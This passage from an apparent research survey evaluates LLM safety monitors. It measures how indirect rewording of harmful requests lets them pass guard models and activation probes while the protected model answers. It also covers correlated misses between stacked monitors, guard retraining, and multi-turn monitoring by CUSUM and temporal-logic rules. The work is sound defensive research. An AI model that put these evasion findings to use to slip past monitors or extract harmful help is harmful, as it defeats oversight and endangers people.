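An ASR measured after steering counts both the harmful requests that the condition missed and those that it caught but the steering failed to stop. On Llama, CAST lowered ASR from 85.4% to 70.9%, so it prevented 17% of the harmful answers. In the formula for residual compliance, *r* · *e* is therefore 0.17. The condition might have caught 17% of the requests and the steering worked every time, or the condition might have caught them all and the steering worked on 17%. The ASR is the same in both cases, but a better detector would help only in the first. Constant refusal steering had an ASR of zero, but it used a different vector and different layers, so its result does not show which case applies to CAST.

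On Qwen3-8B, TRACE's ASR of 30.6% corresponds to about 87 of the 284 harmful cases. The alarm record from a separate run with the same settings shows that only one of the 284 received no edit, so nearly all of the remaining harm must have come through despite editing. The edits were probably too weak, since the system edited about 63% of the tokens in these responses on average. It may still have missed the tokens that mattered most, because a response counts as edited if even one token is edited.

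CARE's evaluation used the same HarmBench classifier as the guard and to measure the final harmful response rate. If the classifier misses a harmful response, the system does not roll back, and the results count the response as safe. The 4.53% of responses still judged harmful under introspection must therefore be mainly ones that the guard flagged and the model failed to repair. That figure excludes the guard's misses, and counting those would require a different judge.

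Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, separated detection failures from intervention failures. They built a gate to detect harmful requests in six languages with little training text, including Swahili and Khmer, and recorded how it classified every prompt that the model still failed to refuse. The gate had classified 93.7% of these prompts as harmless on Gemma-2-9B, 49.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 32.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Moving the gate's threshold could fix most of Gemma's failures, but most of Qwen's require a more effective intervention.

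A miss does more harm in this design than in CAST. When the gate classifies a prompt as harmless, the system removes the harmfulness direction from the activations to prevent needless refusals. If the prompt is harmful, this makes a refusal less likely than with no intervention. With a gate trained only on languages with plenty of text, Llama's average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language raised it to 48.0%.

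## Detection on the requests a model would actually answer

Most evaluations don't record which harmful requests the protected model would answer, so their results aren't enough to calculate the residual floor. Karne scored the test requests with seven monitors and also sampled the model's responses to every request, so readers can calculate the floor directly from the published figures.

### One request in three wordings

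The test set contains 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each a single message in English. Each request has three versions that ask for the same thing. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells it out. Karne used each original request as the version it matched best, which was blunt for 335 requests, direct for 298 and indirect for 14. A language model wrote the other versions, including almost all the indirect ones.

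Two language models checked that each rewrite still made the original request and that each level was clearly more explicit than the one below it. Two people then checked 100 sets of three. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%. When their order differed, it was usually because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the rest is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

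Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the test set has few requests in a category where a miss could be especially harmful.

The protected model was Gemma-4-31B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. It responded to each version eight times, with random sampling so that the responses could differ. A judge model labelled each response as complying, refusing or deflecting. A request counts as *answered* if at least one of the eight responses complied.

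| Wording | Requests answered | Share of 647 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |

The model answered 60 requests, or 9.3%, in the original benchmark wording. Rewording the requests alone raises *c*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from 0.019 to 0.526.

An indirect request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer, so Karne graded the answers against the original request rather than the softer wording. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. Karne calls these the *flipped* requests. For 297 of them (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read about 200 of the answers. One judged that 97% gave the user what the original request had asked for, in usable form, and the other judged that 100% did.

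The count of answered requests is probably a little low, because human raters counted many of the responses that the judge model labeled "deflections" as compliance. They agreed with its refusal labels almost every time.

### Recall on answered requests

The table gives the results for indirect wording, with every monitor at its 1% FPR threshold. The last column is the residual floor, *c*(1 − *r*), where *c* = 0.526.

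| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 39% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 24% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 42% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 41% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 40% |

With Llama Guard 3, about 50% of all the indirect requests pass unflagged and can get an answer from the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that reasons about a written policy before it decides, the figure is about 24%. When the requests are worded bluntly, the model answers only 12 of them. Llama Guard 3 still misses half of those 12, which is about 1% of all the blunt requests.

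The three monitors that read the model's activations catch at least as many of the refused requests as any text guard, but fewer than a quarter of the answered ones. Overall recall obscures this difference because it combines both groups. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, flags 45% of all the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard flags 40%, but Qwen3Guard catches slightly more of the answered ones. Using the linear probe's overall recall of 43% in the formula would give a floor of 30%, when the true figure is 42%.

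These floors apply to a user who can try several times, because a request that drew one compliant response in eight counts the same as one that drew eight. For a single attempt, the floor with Llama Guard 3 could be between about 6%, if each missed request succeeded only once, and 50%. But trying again takes little effort, and a monitor that reads only the prompt normally gives the same verdict each time. gpt-oss-safeguard is the exception. Its scores cluster so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, and Karne used a majority vote over three runs for this monitor's results.

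The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* fits some monitors better than others. On indirect requests, the model would answer only about one in seven of the requests that Llama Guard 3 caught, compared with about half of those that gpt-oss-safeguard caught. On these requests, gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was only slightly lower for answered requests than for refused ones. The gap was wider on direct requests, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones, though the second figure is based on 71 requests.

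Severity could explain part of the gap, because the answered and refused requests at any one level are different. If the model answers the milder requests and the monitors flag the worse ones, recall will differ even if wording has no effect. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and the four text guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, though severity can still vary within a category. The flipped requests are better evidence because each is compared with itself. Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of these 344 requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153.

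Changing the threshold changes how many flipped requests the monitors miss, but does not eliminate the misses. At an FPR of 10%, far too high for most services, WildGuard missed only 39 of the flipped requests, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. At 0.1%, every monitor missed at least 298. The number of misses also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a second collection of real conversations, which triggered more false alarms, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

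Karne repeated the text-guard tests with one other protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard let through 195 of Qwen3-32B's 470 flipped requests. On indirect wording, gpt-oss-safeguard caught answered and refused requests about equally often, while the other three guards again caught answered requests less often than refused ones.

Another way to measure a monitor's contribution is to count its refusals separately from the model's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by distinguishing the guard's fixed refusal message from refusals the model wrote. They sent 100 harmful requests, disguised by an encoding, to each of two models behind WildGuard. The guard blocked 28 to 30, and the models refused 34 to 44 of the rest, so the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. This share can overstate the guard's contribution,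 because the model might have refused some of the requests that the guard blocked.

The pattern may not extend to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the attacks that detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found some internal detectors that recognise successful attacks better than failed ones.

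### Directness read as harm

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording softens, both detect less harm, so the model answers and the monitor does not trigger.

The first evidence comes from the protected model's activations. Karne computed a direction by taking the average activation at the last request token over 100 harmful prompts and subtracting the average over 100 harmless ones. A request's harm reading is its position along this direction, measured in standard deviations among ordinary prompts. Indirect requests that the model refused had an average reading of 3.1, compared with 1.2 for those it answered. For the flipped requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 from the blunt version to the one the model answered.

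Latent Guard effectively applies a threshold to this reading. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.1, which lies between the two group averages, so it catches most refused requests and misses most answered ones. Text guards have no access to the protected model's activations, but Karne found a similar pattern inside Qwen3Guard, where the reading for the flipped requests fell by 2.1 units.

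Those are correlations, so Karne also ran a steering test inside Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the change in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one:

*e* ∝ average of [*h*(blunt) − *h*(indirect)]

*h* is the activation vector at a given layer, and *e* is the directness direction, scaled to length one. Karne then added a multiple of *e* at eight layers to the activations of indirect requests from the other half, leaving the text unchanged. A push of 1 equals the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version. The table shows the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged.

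| Push | Directness direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Directness learned from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Making the activations resemble those of blunter requests was enough to change whether the guard flagged a request. Karne built the direction in the fourth column from 450 harmless prompts written at the same three levels of directness. It contains no information about harmful requests, yet a full push along it made the guard flag 96% of the requests. The third column suggests that the guard does not rely only on the harm direction, although removing one direction could leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

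Karne calls the test consistent with the explanation but not proof of it. The test covers one guard and one way of finding directions, and the published results cover only harmful requests. If the same steering made the guard flag harmless requests just as readily, the guard might be mistaking bluntness for harm, or the steering might make any text look unsafe. Karne did not steer the protected model, so the evidence that a lower harm reading makes that model answer is still correlational.

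### Why a second monitor adds little

If two monitors miss different requests, running both should help. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, with a pair raising an alarm if either of its monitors did. The table shows how many of the 344 flipped requests each of five pairs missed.

| Pair | Each monitor at 1% FPR | Pair held to 1% FPR | Expected at 1% if misses were independent | Scores averaged, 1% FPR |
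|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Latent Guard | 118 | 190 | 192 | 211 |
| Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 121 | 208 | 208 | 172 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 231 | 276 | 261 | 232 |
| Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard | 240 | 299 | 288 | 302 |

The best pair of monitors stopped only eight more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at the same false positive rate (FPR). Each monitor adds its own false alarms, and the pair had a combined FPR of 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 requests. The improvement looks larger in the first column of results because gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153 at a lower FPR.

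To keep the pair's combined false positive rate (FPR) at 1%, each monitor needs a stricter threshold, with an FPR of a little over 0.5% if their false alarms rarely overlap. At 0.5%, WildGuard alone let through 221 of the flipped requests (64%) and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 238 (69%). If their misses were independent, the pair would let through 44% (0.64 × 0.69), or about 153 requests, which is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at an FPR of 1%.

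None of the 21 pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard under this rule. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one pair. Flagging a request when any of the seven monitors raised an alarm, with a shared false alarm budget of 1%, still missed 184 requests. Karne attributes the poor results to shared misses, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. But even with independent misses, only one pair would have done better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, by four requests. Most of the loss on these requests seems to come from dividing the false alarm budget. This comparison covers only the flipped requests, on which nearly all the monitors do badly, so it leaves out one kind of shared failure.

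For two monitors that judge the same prompts, the chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *φ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, independent monitors would both miss 4%. With *φ* at 0.5, they would both miss 12%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured such correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and a filter for improbable text. The researchers used an automated search to optimise attacks against each safeguard separately, with the same 100 harmful requests each time, and recorded which requests got through. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, *φ* ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

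Those correlations are weak evidence of shared blind spots, because some requests are easier to get answered than others whichever safeguard is used, if any. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguard, and the successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than the measurement noise. When the researchers accounted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

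In that comparison, each safeguard faced its own attack prompts, so *φ* measures whether the same requests are vulnerable and cannot be used directly in the formula. The researchers also gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. A high correlation can therefore mean either that two monitors share a weakness or that neither blocks anything.

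Combining separate test results also made the full system look safer than it was. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the combined results implied that 47% of attacks would get past all of them. When the search attacked the six together, 57% did, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The full set of seven let through only 2%, almost entirely because of the guard model, but refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. The guard model alone let through 3% of the first kind of attack and 19% of a second kind that reworded the request itself, even though the second search tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. This fits Karne's finding that guards are weak against rewording.

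Two monitors that work in different ways can still complement each other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When two language-model judges each missed 10.5%, both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence.

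Yang converts these results into an effective number of independent layers:

*n* = ln P(all miss) ÷ ln *g*

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge to about 2.1. No attacker was adapting to the checks in these tests. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from outside their usual domain, and there they complemented the judges less well. Text-matching rules would probably add little against indirect chat requests, whose wording avoids the obvious terms.

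One of Yang's results parallels Karne's argument about recall. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so the complete system was no safer.

### Retraining the guard, one training set at a time

If directness misleads a guard, training it on several wordings of the same request might teach it to ignore directness. Karne split the 647 requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and trained several versions of Qwen3Guard, resetting the threshold to an FPR of 1% each time. Gemma had answered 105 of the 197 test requests when they were worded indirectly, so *c* is 0.533 in the floor column below. XSTest is the set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

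| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Floor | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 41% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 31% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 1% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 6% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
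| The same, plus over-refusal examples | 91% | 5% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both sides, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 7% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary chatbot prompts as the harmless examples, raised recall from 24% to 42% but also made it flag 13.7% of the XSTest prompts. The harmless examples seldom contained words such as "kill", so the guard could learn to treat those words alone as a sign of harm.

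Replacing the original wording with all three versions of each harmful request raised recall to 98%. But indirect wording now appeared only in examples labelled unsafe, and the guard began to flag 16.1% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly. It flagged only 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem.

Karne then rewrote 450 harmless prompts at the same three levels and used them as the harmless examples in the training data. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. Recall on outside tests lost some of its earlier gain but was still 11 points higher than before retraining.

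The XSTest false alarms remained, at 9.4%. A common remedy is to add *hard negatives*, which are harmless prompts that look harmful, so Karne added 1,350 over-refusal examples from OR-Bench. XSTest false alarms fell by only about one point, while recall on the outside tests dropped from 55% to 44%, where it had been before any retraining. Recall on requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly and are labeled "safe", and the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe.

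Recall on the study's own test requests rose slightly, to 91%, so a developer who checked only those requests would have thought the extra examples harmless. But adding the same examples to the guard trained on original wording, without the three wordings to counteract them, cut its recall on answered requests to 4%.

The last version used hard negatives that matched the rest of the training data. Karne took 450 safe requests that contain a harm word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and wrote each at all three levels of directness. Training also included a distillation term, which penalises the new guard for departing from the original guard's verdicts on harmless prompts:

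loss = −log *p*(correct label) + *w* · KL(new verdicts ‖ original verdicts)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty applies only to harmless examples, and *w* sets its strength. The false alarm rate on XSTest fell to 4.8%, about half the earlier rate but still well above the original guard's 0.4%. Recall on answered requests was almost unchanged at 88%. The main drawback was that recall on persuasion requests fell from 36% to 23%, though this was still higher than the original guard's 8%.

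Matched negatives could not replace ordinary harmless prompts in training. When Karne trained a guard with matched negatives as the only harmless examples, the guard gave 7% to 11% of everyday prompts scores close to 1. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% required raising the threshold to 0.9995, and recall on answered requests fell to 40%.

Retraining also helped at other thresholds. At an FPR of 0.1%, the original guard caught none of the answered requests, while the final version caught 60%. Even at an FPR of 10%, the original guard caught only 68%. Retraining Llama Guard 3 on the same training sets had a similar effect, raising recall on answered requests from 5% to 90% in the final version. The side effects were larger for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 13.3% of XSTest prompts even with distillation.

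The recall figures near 90% are probably optimistic for other kinds of indirect wording, because the same model wrote the training and test versions under the same instructions. The gains were much smaller on the outside tests, which are a better guide to unfamiliar wording. However, 21 of the 24 outside test sets are variants of SORRY-Bench. The outside tests also measure recall over all harmful requests, without checking which ones the protected model would answer, so they cannot give a lower bound on recall for the requests it would answer.

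Karne did not retrain any of the monitors that read activations. These monitors may be harder to repair, because retraining a probe does not change the activations it reads. A probe trained on several wordings might still learn to use a part of the vector that depends less on directness.

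## Monitoring harm spread over several turns

Karne sent each harmful request as a single message, so every monitor had the complete request to judge. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, so no single message gives a monitor the complete request.

### One message or the whole conversation

A question about when a building's guards change shifts could come from a new employee or from someone who has spent ten messages planning a break-in. A monitor that scores each message separately gives the question the same score in both conversations.

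La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a limit on defenders that see only part of a conversation. They consider a message that is useful to answer in one conversation but completes a harmful goal in another. A defender that sees only this message must answer it with the same probability *p* in both. An attacker then succeeds with probability at least *p*, so ruling out failure requires *p* = 0, which means refusing the harmless user too. Reading the last few messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that distinguishes the two conversations may have come earlier. The proof concerns defenders that must never fail, so a monitor with a short window could still catch most attacks in practice.

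A monitor may need little memory to track harm spread over several turns. If harm requires *m* pieces of information, an exact monitor may need 2ᵐ memory states to track which pieces have appeared. For 20 pieces, that is about a million states, but storing the current one takes only 20 bits. Recognising a harmful combination can be much harder, because in the worst case the monitor must check every possible combination separately. However, if adding more material never makes a harmful combination harmless, a single check of all the material together is enough.

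Reading the whole conversation can help a monitor catch harm spread over several turns, but it can also cause false alarms, because old evidence stays in view after it has stopped mattering. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured both effects on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In one part of the benchmark, users spread a harmful goal over several requests. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, Gemma 4 26B caught 78% of the harmful transcripts when it read only the agent's current message and 96% when it read everything up to that point.

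Another part tests prompt injection. The harmless transcripts also contain a planted instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation flagged 63% of these harmless transcripts at its strictest threshold. When Pramod and colleagues gave it the same history but asked it to judge the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit. The false alarms therefore came mainly from what the monitor was asked, not from how much text it read.

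### Adding up suspicion with CUSUM

A monitor can also score each turn and carry the evidence forward as a running total. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classical statistical rule for detecting that a process has changed. After turn *i*, it updates the total *G*:

*Gᵢ* = max(0, *Gᵢ*₋₁ + *ℓᵢ*), starting from *G*₀ = 0

The increment *ℓᵢ* is a log-likelihood ratio. If the turn's harm score is three times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one, the increment is ln 3, or 1.10. If the score is half as likely, the increment is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit *h*. Here are two invented conversations with *h* = 3:

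| Turn | Conversation A: likelihood ratio | A: total | Conversation B: likelihood ratio | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.48 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.58 | 1.5 | 0.59 |

No turn in conversation A adds more than 1.10 to the total, but together the turns trigger an alarm at turn 4. The total for conversation B stays well below the alarm threshold. Because the total cannot fall below zero, an attacker cannot use a long harmless opening to offset harmful turns later.

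CUSUM requires the drift, or average increment, to be negative in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins. Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM then has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate, in the limit where false alarms become very rare. If an attacker's messages get the same scores as harmless ones, the drift stays negative during the attack and the total keeps falling back to zero.

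### An audit of CUSUM on four-turn conversations

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six jailbreak defences using six open-weight models run on a local workstation. One defence was a sequential monitor, which decides after every turn whether to halt the conversation. Its developers had not specified how to combine evidence across turns, so the auditors chose CUSUM (cumulative sum) and set the threshold on validation data to meet a false alarm budget.

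They ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model. The jailbreak prompts came mainly from public sources, and nobody adapted them to evade the monitor.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No successful jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |

The monitor missed 2,220 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, a recall of 12.11%, and its reported false positive rate was 15.1%. It flagged 13.8% of all conversations, so flagging the same number at random would have caught slightly more jailbreaks.

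In this set of attacks, 42.1% of the conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, not counting any benefit from the alarms. If every alarm had stopped the conversation before the harm occurred, the rate would still have been 37.0%.

The 15.1% is probably a poor estimate of the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because the 3,474 conversations without a successful jailbreak seem to be attacks that the model resisted, not everyday chats. If so, many of the 523 "false alarms" were correct detections. The monitor would then have caught 15.1% of the attacks that failed and 12.1% of those that worked, a small gap in the same direction as the one Karne found for single messages.

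The results for individual models also suggest that a model's alarm rate is a poor measure of harm. The monitor flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4 and only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, but 21.0% of the Gemma 4 conversations ended in a jailbreak, compared with 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1. An operator who counted alarms would have thought Gemma 4 was at greater risk. Single-message tests would not have revealed DeepSeek-R1's weakness either, because it refused all 100 single-turn attacks in the audit when it had no defence.

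### Why the optimality guarantee does not apply

Pratap and colleagues attribute the misses to a lack of drift. Each message was polite and looked harmless, so its score stayed in the normal range and the running total did not build up. This does not contradict Lorden's theorem, because its precondition was not met. A running total can combine many weak signs of harm, but it cannot detect harm that exists only in the relation between messages unless each turn's score already reflects that relation.

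Even with some drift, the theorem would not guarantee an alarm within four turns. It compares the delays of different rules, and even the shortest possible delay may be longer than the conversation.

The evidence for missing drift is indirect because the published results give alarm counts but not the increments at each turn. They also combine two scorers. Half of the conversations used a keyword scorer, which can easily miss reworded requests, and half used a language model. If the successful jailbreaks were evenly divided between the scorers and the keyword scorer caught none of them, the language model's recall would still be only about 24%. Pratap and colleagues say the most important follow-up is to report results for each scorer separately.

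The sequential monitor's developers reported a 93% defence success rate on DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful tasks split into smaller requests. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues builds on the same tasks, and one of the developers' prompts reached 94% recall there at an FPR of at most 10%. Pratap and colleagues think the individual requests in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than those in the audit. The decision rules also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Still, high recall on one set of multi-turn attacks does not carry over to all others.

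### Checking the dialogue against written rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a monitor that looks for forbidden combinations of events instead of adding up scores. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built Kelp.) The October 2026 system works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply, which the system holds in a buffer.
2. A set of 52 fixed text patterns looks for evidence in the user's message and the reply. Further checks connect this evidence to earlier turns.
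3. The system converts the evidence into 15 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful goal or the reply contains procedural detail.
4. Ten rules test combinations of these facts. Four apply within one turn and six across two consecutive turns.
5. If the conversation matches a rule, the system withholds the reply and records the turns and phrases responsible. Otherwise, it releases the reply.

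The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. One of them is

**F**(harmful goal ∧ **X**(request to continue ∧ harmful help))

**F** means "at some turn" and **X** means "at the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful goal and in the next turn asks the model to continue, and the model gives specific help without refusing. Some of the 15 facts record whether an earlier goal is still active, so the rules can use evidence from more than two turns.

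A harmful request alone can't trigger an alarm, because every rule requires evidence that the model has helped. This should prevent many alarms on attempts the model refuses.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,075 complete dialogues. For comparison, WildGuard classified each turn separately at its own threshold and raised an alarm if it flagged any turn. The fourth column is calculated from the number of extra detections that the cross-turn rules produced.

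| Test set | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard FPR | Recall without cross-turn rules | WildGuard recall | WildGuard FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 97% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 88% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 80% | 53.9% | 2.2% |

The cross-turn rules added 184 correct detections and only 5 false alarms on SafeMTData. But SpecGuard had most of its advantage over WildGuard without them, although some of the rules that apply within one turn also use facts about the earlier conversation.

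Different thresholds explain part of the gap with the guard models. ShieldGemma caught only 9.5% of the harmful English dialogues at an FPR of 0.2%. But its AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.943 for SpecGuard, so a looser threshold would have given it much higher recall.

Li and colleagues plot the share of harmful dialogues detected against how much of the dialogue has passed, but they do not report the average turn of the first alarm. By the midpoint, the full set of rules had detected more harmful dialogues than the four same-turn rules alone. In live use, the buffer would hold back only the reply that completes a forbidden pattern.

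Li and colleagues prove that the system applies its rules exactly as written, but the proof does not cover errors in finding the 15 facts those rules use. If an attacker words a request so that the text patterns miss it, the system applies the rules to the wrong facts. Their threat model assumes an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, but they report no test against one who tries to evade the monitor. They acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

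This gap in testing matters more for a system that relies on fixed patterns. Pratap and colleagues warn that keyword scorers do not trigger when an attacker paraphrases, and SpecGuard's patterns could have the same weakness. Li and colleagues developed the patterns and rules on other datasets and fixed them before the evaluation, which makes the high recall more credible for the kinds of dialogue they tested.

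### How errors add up over a conversation

La Malfa and colleagues also derive limits on the damage that an imperfect monitor can allow over a conversation of *N* turns. They define two error rates:

- *δ*_FN is the highest probability, over all histories where an answer would be unsafe, that the monitor judges the history safe.
- *δ*_FP is the highest probability, over all histories where a harmless user needs an answer, that the monitor judges the history risky.

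If the system refuses whenever the monitor reports a risk, and a conversation consisting only of refusals is always safe, then

P(harmful outcome) ≤ *N* · *δ*_FN

If a conversation ends in harm, it must have been unsafe for the model to give its last answer, and the monitor must have missed this. The probability of such a miss is at most *δ*_FN at each turn. Adding these probabilities over *N* turns shows that the probability of harm is at most *Nδ*_FN.

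With a *δ*_FN of 1%, the limit is 20% for a conversation of 20 turns. Keeping the limit at 1% over 50 turns would require a *δ*_FN of 0.02%. The limit applies to one conversation, so an attacker who can start a new conversation gets another *N* turns.

For harmless users, the expected helpfulness is at least

(1 − *δ*_FP) × the helpfulness with a perfect monitor

This limit doesn't get worse as the conversation gets longer, because it assumes that a false alarm loses only one answer and that the benefits of separate answers add up. If a false alarm ends the whole conversation, the loss does grow with the conversation's length. The limit also assumes that the user's messages are fixed in advance.

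The result requires the monitor to use fresh randomness at every turn, independent of the history and of its other verdicts. An attacker chooses each message after seeing what happened before. With independent randomness, earlier verdicts give no information about the random part of the next one, so the same limit on the miss probability applies however the conversation reached that point. The proof adds the miss probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it does not treat repeated checks as independent chances to catch the attack.

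Most probes and guard models give the same verdict every time they read the same history. The definition allows such monitors, but their miss probability for any particular history is either 0 or 1. One missed history makes *δ*_FN equal to 1, and the limit on the probability of harm is then *N*, a limit that every probability satisfies.

An operator therefore can't use a 10% miss rate from a test set as *δ*_FN in the formula, because the test measures an average over conversations, while *δ*_FN describes the worst conversation an attacker could find. La Malfa and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor may learn to classify nearly all typical conversations correctly and still have a rare blind spot that an attacker can use every time.

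### Early, timely and late alarms

In their test of single responses, Kavumba and colleagues counted any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence as on time. Pramod and colleagues also limit how early an alarm may come. Their harm window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it takes the action that completes the attacker's overall goal.

At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it finishes stealing data. An alarm anywhere from message 25 through 68 gets full credit. An alarm at message 1 is early, and one at message 71 is late. Only the first alarm counts, so a monitor that fires too soon cannot recover the credit with a later alarm.

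Here are the results for Gemma 4 26B on harmful goals spread over several requests, with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| Whole history, judging the intent of the conversation | 96% | 17% |
| Whole history, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
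| Quotes extracted from the history, then judged | 93% | 50% |

Across the seven monitor designs in the main comparison, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 and timing credit from 0.14 to 0.50; a design outside that comparison got 0.06. Pramod and colleagues used the test data to choose the best threshold separately for recall and timing. When they instead fixed the threshold on separate data, timing credit fell by about 0.12 on average.

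Early alarms account for almost all of the difference between recall and timing credit, so a timing credit of 0.17 doesn't mean that 83% of the harm got through. If the aim is only to prevent harm, stopping an attack too early works as well as stopping it on time. But when an alarm is early, the agent has not yet done anything harmful, so the operator has less evidence to justify the interruption.

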